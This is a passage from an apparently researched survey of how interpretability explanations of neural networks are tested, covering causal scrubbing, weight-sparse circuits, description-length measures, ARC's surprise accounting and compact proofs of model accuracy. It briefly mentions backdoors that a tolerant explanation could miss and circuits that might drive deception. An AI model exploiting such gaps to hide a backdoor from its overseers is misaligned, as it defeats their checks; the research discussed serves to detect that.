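Redwood tests whether a part of a model is irrelevant to a behaviour by replacing the part's activations with activations from other inputs, which is called resampling. A part is irrelevant if it carries no information that the behaviour needs. Deleting even an irrelevant part could disrupt the behaviour, because later layers may depend on the part's usual range of values. Resampling keeps that range and breaks only the link with the current input.

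| Replacement value | What the ablation removes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything, including constant values that later layers rely on | Zero is arbitrary, and the part may never produce it |
| Average over a set of inputs | Whatever varies within the set | The part may never produce the average, and its normal variation disappears |
| Value on a random input | The link with the current input | Few explanations score well |
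| Value on a closely matched input | Only what differs between the two inputs | It misses parts that act the same way on both |

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Its average is 0, a value that later layers have never received from it, and nobody can know in advance whether receiving it will help or hurt the model's predictions.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) later defended replacing activations with averages. It argues that an unfamiliar value should harm performance much more often than help it, so averages are unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The researchers also found that averages give more complete circuits than swaps between closely matched inputs. In one of their tasks, the two matched prompts always use the same variable name, so swapping activations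 between them never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name and would not reveal it.

### What scrubbing found in two small models

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Redwood's researchers believed they already understood this model. They thought two attention heads checked whether the sequence had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and began with an opening one, and that a third checked that no parenthesis closed before it had opened.

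Redwood tested this basic claim together with more detailed claims about how the heads get their information. Adding the details for only the first two heads gave a score of 88%, and adding them for only the third head gave 84%. Adding both sets lowered the score to 72%. More specific hypotheses allow more swaps, and the most specific one combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. Redwood concluded that its account was subtly wrong in several ways.

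A percentage means little without the hypothesis behind it. A researcher who claims only that the whole model somehow matters allows no swaps and scores 100%. A drop from 88% to 72% may mean that the researcher is now claiming more about the model.

The second test concerned induction in a model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records, at each token, which token came before it. When a token appears again, a head in the second layer finds the token that followed it last time and predicts that one. This account recovered only 35% of the loss on text where induction is likely to help.

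Redwood raised the score to 86% with three changes. It let the second-layer head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, let more information from the first layer reach that head, and added a special description of three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. Part of the improvement came from learning more about the model, but part came from claiming that less of the model was irrelevant, which makes any hypothesis easier to satisfy.

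### Wrong explanations that pass

Redwood Research described several ways in which a false or incomplete hypothesis can still score well.

The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. If every text about Texas in a dataset also mentioned oil, a researcher could mislabel an oil detector as a Texas detector and every permitted swap would still work. The mistake would only matter on new text, where a safety guarantee has to hold.

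A researcher can also overlook parts that hold a behaviour back. Models sometimes combine a rule of thumb with parts that suppress it where it doesn't apply. On inputs where the rule does apply, the suppressing parts only reduce performance, so scrubbing them away improves the result and can hide the fact that the hypothesis omits them. The scrubbed model may also look better than it should when two parts interfere with each other in a correlated way, because resampling them separately removes some of the interference.

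The dataset also limits the method, which can only swap activations between inputs that agree on the relevant feature. If the feature is detailed, only one input may have it. Redwood gives the example of a text with a certain first name at three exact positions and a certain last name at three others, which probably occurs once on the whole web. Continuous features cause a similar problem because the basic method requires their values to be exactly equal.

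Redwood proposed an adversarial fix for cases where a mechanism is hidden. After one side proposes a hypothesis, an opponent makes it more specific in whatever way changes the score most. If the hypothesis leaves out a suppressing part, the opponent adds it and the score falls. This would make it much harder to omit something important, but it relies on the opponent finding the omission. Redwood accepts that its explanations, unlike mathematical proofs, can be overturned by later arguments.

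### Redwood's change of mind

A few months after publication, a member of the Redwood Research team wrote that they no longer knew how to interpret the percentages. A score of 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically right. With the much lower scores they usually got, they could not tell whether the explanations were missing only minor details or were too incomplete to be useful for safety.

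Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that he still thought it was by far the most reasonable measure of how much someone had explained. But he considered its main contribution to be negative results, such as the findings that induction heads were more complicated than many people had claimed and that the indirect-object circuit scored only moderately well. He wrote that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that was not a toy, and he did not expect anyone to. Redwood stopped working on interpretability within months. Shlegeris was glad that it had, and wished they had "never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations".

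He also suggested that few others had adopted the method because it is annoying to implement and because it makes explanations look bad, which he thought was fair.

One commenter agreed that low scores had discouraged people but pointed out that the method had been useful on very small models. This commenter had written a version of causal scrubbing and used it to check the published explanation of how a small transformer does modular addition, and the explanation held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles. Another commenter liked the method but worried that it was too strict a standard for calling something a circuit. Someone else asked whether Shlegeris's pessimism extended to circuits without labels, where researchers only identify which parts produce the behaviour. A colleague of Shlegeris had no strong view but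 said the answer would probably depend on the model's design and on how small the circuit had to be.

The disagreement is narrower than the tone of the exchange suggests. No one disputed that some explanations of tiny models pass, but the exchange produced none that passes for a large model. The low scores could mean that large models have no faithful explanation short enough to understand, or that attention heads are the wrong parts to build an explanation from.

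### Training models to have small circuits

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tested the second possibility by training sparse transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one in a thousand weights remained in their sparsest models. Each neuron then connected to only a few others, which made it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

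The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they trained a set of on-off switches, one for every neuron and every channel through which a layer reads or writes. The training rewarded good performance on the task and penalised the number of switches left on. Switching a part off fixed it at its average value. They generally accepted a circuit once its loss on the task reached 0.15 nats, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

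At any given loss, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of similar ability. One sparse circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer computes two numbers at each token. One indicates whether the token is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where the model predicts the closing mark.

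Another circuit computes how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the earlier text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This correct prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's faithfulness score, because it was about inputs that had played no part in finding the circuit.

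Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, largely because AI chips are built for dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models of this kind ever to reach the frontier. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and each circuit they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day. Replying to Leo Gao's announcement of the work, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles behind a model's important decisions, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons.

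One way around this problem is to use a sparse model to study an ordinary one. The researchers trained the two together, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. They then changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on colons and new lines, showed a weaker effect. The researchers call these results preliminary.

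### Small circuits that the model does not use

The sparse circuits still do not pass causal scrubbing. Half of the test gives a supposedly irrelevant part the value it would have on a random input. Gao and colleagues report that even this half was much harder to satisfy than replacing the part's value with an average. They say their method does not perform well on the other half, which tests what the parts mean.

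In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori repeated the work on small models trained on children's stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits that look understandable, but he also found more specific problems. He gave the switch-training procedure a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a sentence about a boy with "is" and a sentence about a girl with "when". The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she". The model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task, so the procedure must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

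He also found circuits that did a real task in the wrong way. In one, an attention head that normally looks back at a person's name attended equally to every word. Some nodes responded to different things once the rest of the model was turned off. One that normally responded to male names responded to female names instead.

The most worrying result came from sentences with two people, where the model has to choose "him" or "her" for the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. He ran the procedure 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits chose the opposite of the second person's gender, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender. The full model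 was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it could not have been relying on that rule.

The OpenAI argument that ablation with averages rarely makes a circuit look better than it is may hold for a circuit that someone proposes in advance. But a procedure that searches huge numbers of circuits for one that performs well will find the rare cases in which unfamiliar values happen to help. One researcher who replied to Drori had seen the same thing in other work, and explained that a search can choose ablations whose damage to the model cancels out. The researcher suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded parts to ablate, so that a circuit could not depend on a lucky combination.

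Drori's results don't show that every circuit in the OpenAI study is wrong. He mostly set activations to zero because this gave him smaller circuits, but he later thought that replacing them with their averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes. He blames the search procedure and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea.

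Methods that do not search for small circuits can also misrepresent a model's mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* examines the kind of substitute network that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the Dallas answer. In a toy model whose mechanism was known, the substitute could represent a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts while still matching the model's behaviour. The direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" might therefore be a real shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku or a product of the method.

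Other follow-up work has avoided choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ablated single weights, found the text on which each one mattered, and had a language model write a short rule describing that text. They counted a weight as interpretable only if the rule also worked on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models passed, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Most nonzero weights therefore failed this test even in the sparse models, which were designed to be readable. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

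Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) studies an image model with 70% or 90% of its weights removed. The circuits for recognising particular classes of image had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, respectively, but made up no smaller a share of the remaining weights. Counted in units instead of weights, the circuits grew slightly, though with 90% of weights removed, this growth was no longer detectable when the researchers used activations from other images instead of averages.

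## Is understanding a network the same as describing it more briefly?

Causal scrubbing and the fraction of loss recovered both give a perfect score to an explanation that keeps the whole model, because they measure how well an explanation fits but don't penalize its length. Some researchers want to add a length penalty because they think of an explanation as a kind of compression.

The usual way to set the price is the minimum description length principle, which comes from information theory. It counts the bits that one person would have to send another so that the second person could recover the data:

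total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

The best explanation has the smallest total. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies this to neural networks. The data are the model's behaviour, the first term measures the explanation's complexity, and the second measures how much it gets wrong.

### A rule and its exceptions

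Suppose a small network takes a whole number from 0 to 1,023 and outputs yes or no. It outputs yes for even numbers and no for odd ones, except for four numbers that get the opposite output.

| Description | Explanation | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of every answer | 1,024 bits | 0 bits | 1,024 bits |
| Rule with its exceptions | 20 bits | 50 bits | 70 bits |
| Rule alone | 20 bits | None | 20 bits, but four answers are wrong |

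The 20 bits are an assumed length for the rule "yes if even". The corrections take 10 bits to state how many exceptions there are, plus 10 bits to identify each one. The rule with its exceptions is far shorter than the table. If half the numbers were exceptions with no pattern, the rule would save nothing and the table would be the best description.

The rule alone is enough only if a few errors are acceptable. Gauderis and colleagues recommend setting an error tolerance and then looking for the shortest explanation within it. If the tolerance were an average error of 1%, the rule alone would pass even if one of the four exceptions triggered a backdoor.

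### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, uses a related method to judge explanations of why a particular network behaves as it does. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) gives the formula:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the coincidences noted in the explanation, such as a part that could just as easily have been different. The second is how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation.

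ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves each pass the same eight inputs through seven AND or OR gates, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. ARC scores four attempts to explain why:

1. With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE. The total is 0 + 256 = 256 bits.
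2. The final gate is an OR. Pointing this out costs 1 bit, because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three-quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries only log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits, of surprise. The total is 1 + 106.25 = 107.25 bits.
3. The NOT gates follow a pattern. In the first layer, exactly one of each matching pair of connections in the two halves has a NOT gate. In later layers, both connections have one or neither does. This costs 15 more bits for 15 pairs. The two halves now tend to disagree slightly, which raises the chance of TRUE to about 78%. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits.
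4. Wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This costs 7 more bits. The bottom half is therefore the exact opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. The total is 23 + 0 = 23 bits.

The third attempt improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit, but the fourth depends on it, so someone who kept only the observations that clearly improved the total would have stopped too early.

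The shortest description of the 256 outputs would be "always TRUE", which doesn't explain why this particular circuit produces them. ARC's 23-bit explanation does, and it can also cover untested inputs. Suppose someone had tried only 100 inputs and got TRUE every time. The OR-gate explanation would then total 42.5 bits, so the full pattern would still have the lowest total at 23, and it would also determine the outputs for the other 156 inputs. After only 50 tests, however, the OR-gate explanation would have the lowest total at 21.75 bits, and it doesn't rule out a FALSE.

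ARC also proposes judging whether an explanation is finished by comparing its total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. If they match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The comparison is easy in the example because whoever built the circuit chose the top half at random, then copied and negated it. In 2024, ARC was still designing methods for trained networks. It expected to have to fit the explanation while the model was training, partly to account for any backdoors.

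### Which length should an explanation shorten?

The circuit's description is already short. For someone who knows the wiring, 15 bits are enough to specify which gates are AND and which are OR, and 30 more specify where the NOT gates are. But a person with this complete 45-bit description would still have to notice the pattern or run all 256 cases to learn that the output is always TRUE.

In an online exchange about large models, Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that it was premature to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's length and its accuracy. He said he did not understand how GPT-4 can talk, in the same way that a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. He wanted the equivalent of a basic understanding of combustion engines, rather than a description of every plate and cable. Ultimately, he wanted a sketch of Python code that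 could talk and that he could write himself, without training a network.

Jason Gross, who had led a study that turned explanations of a small model into proofs of its accuracy, answered that Bushnaq had the wrong length in mind, because the brute-force description to improve on is the trace of running the network on all its training data, not the list of its weights. He thought a frame-by-frame account of the car would eventually convince a scholar who understood how a spark forms and how gasoline burns. The scholar's only remaining difficulty would be holding the whole account in their head at once. A neural network's building blocks are ordinary arithmetic operations, which people already understand.

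The trace of a model's computation is far longer than its list of weights. If a model with a billion weights trains on a trillion tokens, one pass over that data takes about 10²¹ multiplications, or a trillion for every weight. An explanation could be longer than the list of weights and still be a tiny fraction of the trace. Another participant guessed that turning a very small story-writing model into readable code would produce tens to hundreds of megabytes. One such model has 21 million weights, which take up about 42 megabytes at two bytes each, so the code might be no shorter than the weights. The code could still be a good explanation if it let people predict what the model does without running it.

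Cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data in a fixed way, are the opposite case. The programs that compute them are short, but nobody knows how to predict their outputs without running them, and ARC would not expect to do better than treating those outputs as random.

Gross's measure suits safety better, because safety claims cover all of a model's runs. But it doesn't fully answer Bushnaq's question of how any machine could talk at all, which a much shorter trace of GPT-4 might not explain. Others in the exchange doubted that the short, illuminating sketch he wanted exists.

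### Choosing features by description length

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to use as few active features as possible on each input. Taken to the extreme, this would produce a separate feature for every possible text, with exactly one active at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, avoid this by counting the bits needed to send the features for one token:

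description length ≈ *L* × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

Here *L* is the number of active features, *B* is the number of bits used for each feature's strength, and *D* is the number of features in the list. Each feature takes more bits to name when the list is longer.

They applied the formula to an existing autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 of which are active per token. At 7 bits for each active feature's strength, the description takes about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 original activations at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. For the extreme case of one feature per possible 128-token text, the paper reports 13,993 bits, but its own formula gives only about 2,006. The published figure appears to come from multiplying *B* by log₂ *D* instead of adding them. The autoencoder has the shortest description either way, but the comparison favors it because its description accounts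 for only 93% of the variance, while the other two are exact.

Ayonrinde and colleagues then used description length to choose between autoencoders that were trained on images of handwritten digits and had the same reconstruction error. Those with short lists of features and many active features learned small fragments of digits. Those with long lists and few active features learned something close to whole digits from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which it could reuse in different digits.

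Minimising description length can also prevent an autoencoder from splitting features unnecessarily. Suppose half of all texts are in French and half are legal documents, and the two properties are independent. With one feature for each property, an average of one feature is active per text, and describing which ones are active takes 2 bits. An autoencoder could instead learn three features: "French only", "legal only" and "both". Training for sparsity favours this split because the average number of active features falls to 0.75. But the description grows to 2.43 bits. The third feature shortens the description only if French and legal texts occur together often enough.

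### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to a network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits all of a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. The network should need as few components as possible on any given input, and each component should be as simple as possible.

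They derive the last two requirements from description length. Each component that the network uses on an input costs

log₂ *C* + α × rank

bits, where *C* is the number of components and α is the number of bits of precision. The rank is the number of simple pieces in the component, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. For example, suppose *C* is 1,024 and α is 8. Two pieces that always work together cost 36 bits as separate components but only 26 as one. The formula therefore gives a reason to count them as a single mechanism.

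This first method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. But every component took up as much memory as the whole network, and the method worked only within a narrow range of settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the large components with rank-one pieces. They trained small networks to predict how much each piece matters on a given input, then checked the predictions by weakening the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts. The new method worked on the original three toy networks and two harder ones.

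The 2026 successor, which split up the weights of a small language model, covers 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. It leaves out the ones that convert tokens to vectors and back. Its training includes the same kind of search for damaging combinations that the researchers later used to test the result.

Bushnaq and colleagues explain the need for such a strict test with a decomposition that is really a lookup table. For each training text, it has a component that reproduces the model's output on that text and is labeled unimportant on all others. A final component makes the total equal the real weights. This decomposition adds up correctly, uses one component per text and gives exactly the right outputs, but reveals nothing about how the network works. It fails only when some of the "unimportant" components are left switched on, because they interfere with the output. Nobody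 knows how much of this interference a good decomposition should withstand.

Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation close to Gross's point. Their method shortens the description of the weights used on an input, but they ultimately want a short description of the computation. They have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is. Their diagrams show which pieces influence which others, but the diagrams alone are not enough to calculate the model's output.

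In announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that the method was more or less ready for larger models. One reader worried that it relies on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, while circuits that drive deception might be active much of the time. The reply was that the method had already found a mechanism for attending to the previous token, which the model uses on nearly every token. But the method would have trouble separating several mechanisms in the same layer if they were all always in use.

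Some early evidence suggests that the pieces correspond to real structure. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece. In a hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, fine-tuning worked better once the author restricted it to the one piece whose description mentioned only German.

### Objections to measuring understanding by length

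The length of a description in bits depends on the language it is written in. "Yes if even" is short only in a language that has a word for "even". ARC's count has the same weakness, since specifying an OR gate takes 1 bit only if AND and OR are equally likely. If 15 out of 16 gates in such circuits were ORs, specifying an OR would take less than a tenth of a bit.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish three kinds of simplicity: the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of the shortest program that generates it, and its own length relative to the background theory the reader already has. The three can rank the same explanations differently. One reply to the last measure's dependence on the reader is that the sender can include a dictionary, which adds a fixed length however long the explanation is. That matters little to a computer reading a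 long explanation, but a person still has to learn the dictionary. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends on the reader's goals, prior beliefs and abilities, and propose minimising a substitute that a computer can calculate from the model's structure.

A short description can also be as hard to understand as a zip file. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately and combine the results. Otherwise, a reader of the GPT-2 autoencoder might have to consider over 300 million pairs of features. This requirement comes from the limits of human memory, and a low bit count doesn't guarantee that a description meets it.

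Much of the information in a language model may not be compressible. No rule derives "Austin" from "Texas", so an explanation of how a model names state capitals has to include a list of them. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. By that standard, a list of 50 capitals could be a complete explanation, and so could a list of several hundred million unrelated facts, though nobody could read all of the longer list.

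## Can an explanation be turned into a proof of how the model performs?

A short explanation can still be wrong. One way to test an explanation is to use it in a mathematical proof about the model, since any mistakes in it weaken what researchers can prove. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proving statements of the form "this model gives the right answer on at least 70% of inputs".

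Researchers could prove a model's exact accuracy without an explanation by running it on every possible input and counting the right answers, but this takes a huge number of steps. They could also prove with no work that the accuracy is at least 0%. A good explanation should let them write a compact proof, meaning one that establishes a lower bound close to the true accuracy in far fewer steps than running every input.

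### How a compact proof works

The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a program, the verifier, never returns a number above a model's true accuracy. The second is the record of running the verifier on a particular model's weights. The record is much longer than the argument, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of operations the verifier performs.

Researchers either build their explanation into the verifier or supply it as an extra input. In both cases, the verifier can't assume the explanation is correct. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) requires the result to be a valid lower bound on the model's accuracy whatever explanation the researchers supply. Without this requirement, they could supply "the accuracy is 100%" as the explanation and the verifier could return 100% as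 the bound.

The verifier in effect replaces everything the explanation leaves out with whichever possible values would do the most damage. It counts an input as right only if the model would still answer correctly with those values, so it may miss inputs that the real model gets right. A mistake in the explanation can therefore lower the bound but can't make it false. With loss recovered, by contrast, leaving something out can raise the score.

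Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the method as a way to grade explanations that researchers found by other means. A more accurate explanation should give a higher bound, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

### Picking the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues studied transformers with one attention head, no MLP layer and 8,320 weights. Each model reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. They trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, or seeds, and the models' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

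The models' attention head attends more to larger numbers and then copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4 on average. On the input 59, 59, 59, 60, the single 60 therefore gets slightly more attention than the three 59s together, so the model should output 60. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens on roughly one input in 7,000. The order of the numbers also hardly matters, since accuracy did not fall when the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

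They then wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof is so named because doubling the range of possible numbers multiplies the computation by eight. It relies on attention taking a weighted average of what it copies. In the input 10, 30, 60, 20, a mixture of 10 and 30 can't do more harm than the worse of the two would do alone, so the verifier can skip this input and check simpler ones, such as 10, 10, 60, 20 and 30, 30, 60, 20. The verifier also assumes the numbers appear in the worst possible order. These shortcuts reduce computation by a factor of about four million but leave nearly 800,000 inputs uncertified,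 although the model gets almost all of them right.

The sub-cubic proof uses the whole explanation. Numbers far below the largest get little attention, so the verifier treats them as a group and assumes the most damaging one is present. It also finds the worst case for different parts of the model separately, so it can combine conditions that never occur together. For example, it may treat the last number as 12 when bounding one part and as 50 when bounding another.

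Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies, 100 of them sub-cubic. One algebraic trick reduces how much these impossible combinations lower the bound. Without it, the accuracy they could prove fell from 70% to 35%, with the same explanation and about the same amount of computation. A low bound can therefore result from a clumsy proof rather than a poor explanation. But the bounds also depended on how well the explanation fitted the model. Many of the proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to, and they tended to give higher bounds for models where this was closer to true.

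The last column of the table counts the numbers that someone would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. For brute force, this means 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ inputs, or about a billion numbers. The sub-cubic proof reduces the count to about 8,000, which is close to the number of weights in the model. This is an enormous saving if the thing to shorten is the trace of the computation, as Jason Gross argues, but hardly any saving compared with the list of weights.

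### Why small errors ruin a proof

The main obstacle to longer-range use of the method is what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, small errors with no pattern that anyone knows how to describe. A proof has to cover every possibility, so it must allow for these errors adding up in the worst way.

This happened even in the one-layer models. Their attention scores come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers), and the product is almost entirely one pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention. That pattern's strength averages about 7,800, while the next strongest is about 13. Keeping only the main pattern in the product causes only a small error. To save more computation, the researchers tried simplifying each of the four matrices before multiplying them. Each simplification left a small error, and they could not show without heavy computation that the four errors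 would not reinforce one another. They therefore had to allow for a worst case orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless.

Something similar happened when they simplified a path that bypasses the attention head and barely affects the answer. They could prove 63% accuracy using a bound on the leftover error designed for this problem, but only 0.0003%, or about 57 right answers out of 16.8 million, using a standard bound.

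The problem gets worse with depth. Suppose each number in a layer is the sum of 100 numbers from the layer before, with random plus and minus signs. If those 100 numbers have small random errors, most of the errors cancel, and the total error is typically about 10 times as large as a single one. In the worst case, it is 100 times as large. Each layer therefore multiplies the overestimate by another 10, so after five layers the worst-case estimate is 100,000 times too large. If the true error in the final scores is 0.001 and the right answer leads by 0.5, three layers are enough to make the proof fail, and fewer are enough if the layers are much wider.

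A better explanation may not lead to a better proof. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why random errors don't build up across a network's layers. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of proving what happens in the worst case.

### Group operations and an MLP layer

Wu and colleagues used the method to settle a disagreement. They studied networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, and so 14,400 pairs. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had argued in 2023 that such networks multiply matrices that represent the rearrangements. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead sort the rearrangements into classes called cosets. Wu and colleagues found structure that both studies had missed. The networks learn a small set of points in space, and each rearrangement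 shuffles those points.

Their verifier works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other. The explanation implies that this margin is the same for every input, so one run of the idealised network is enough.
3. For each input, calculate a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
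4. Count the input as correct if the margin is larger than that limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The average proven lower bound was 50.4%, with about half of the networks near 100% and most of the others at zero. The researchers found that many of the networks where the proof failed did not follow the explanation. Excluding those networks raised the average to 91.7%. The verifier took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

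The coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Stander and colleagues had supported it with interventions on the network, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from the same interventions on a network that could not have worked that way. Here the proofs were better than the interventions at separating explanations. A bound of zero is still weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal explanation into a proof takes judgement. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset explanation may have been harsher than necessary.

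*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to an MLP layer in a transformer. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after dividing by 59. Earlier explanations of such networks described the MLP layer's inputs and outputs but not how the layer turns one into the other. Yip and colleagues found that the layer's 512 neurons estimate the area under a curve by adding up rectangles, one per neuron. They found the same basic pattern throughout 100 of the 151 networks they trained.

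In the network the researchers studied most closely, the rectangles missed the true area by 3% to 5%. They could prove only that the error was at most 48% to 70% using a number of steps proportional to the layer's size. They knew that places with too many rectangles partly cancel out places with too few, but could not find an efficient way to include this in the proof. The proof also bounds the layer's output, not the network's accuracy. The network has about 200,000 weights and appears to be the largest trained network for which anyone had published a compact proof of any kind by 2026.

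### Estimates in place of proofs

ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has pursued the alternative they suggest, which is to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without proving that the estimate is right. Its researchers call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument or, more recently, a mechanistic estimate. They presume that two quantities are independent unless they know of a connection, and they revise the estimate if someone finds one. In the example of random errors, they would expect the total to grow by a factor of about 10 per layer instead of 100.

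ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains why this could matter for safety. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million runs of the model, but seeing all three conditions occur together would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

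This estimate depends on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If the second and third always hold when the first does, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A proof would have had to allow for this possibility, whereas a heuristic estimate would be wrong until someone noticed the connection. No one could tell from the estimate itself that anything was missing.

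Mechanistic estimates also differ from testing. Suppose a program outputs 1 on a hundred inputs that someone happens to try. Using a sampling method, they would conclude that the program nearly always outputs 1. Using a mechanistic method, they would count those hundred inputs but conclude nothing about the others until they understood enough about how the program works to expect the same result.

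ARC's researchers conjecture that, given a suitable explanation of the network, mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. They call this the matching sampling principle. The explanation can be no longer than roughly the list of the network's weights. It must also work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that it can't simply contain the answer. The researchers hope to build the explanation during training, using no more computation than the training itself.

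An algorithm would use the explanation, so people wouldn't have to understand it. It could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. A developer with such an explanation might be able to predict how often a model would fail without knowing how it works. ARC contrasts this approach with most interpretability research, which aims to give humans a partial understanding of the network.

### How likely is an output that nobody has seen?

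ARC most wants to do better than sampling on rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines the task as estimating the probability that a model's output has a certain property when its input comes from a stated distribution. Sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because the property would almost never turn up in either case.

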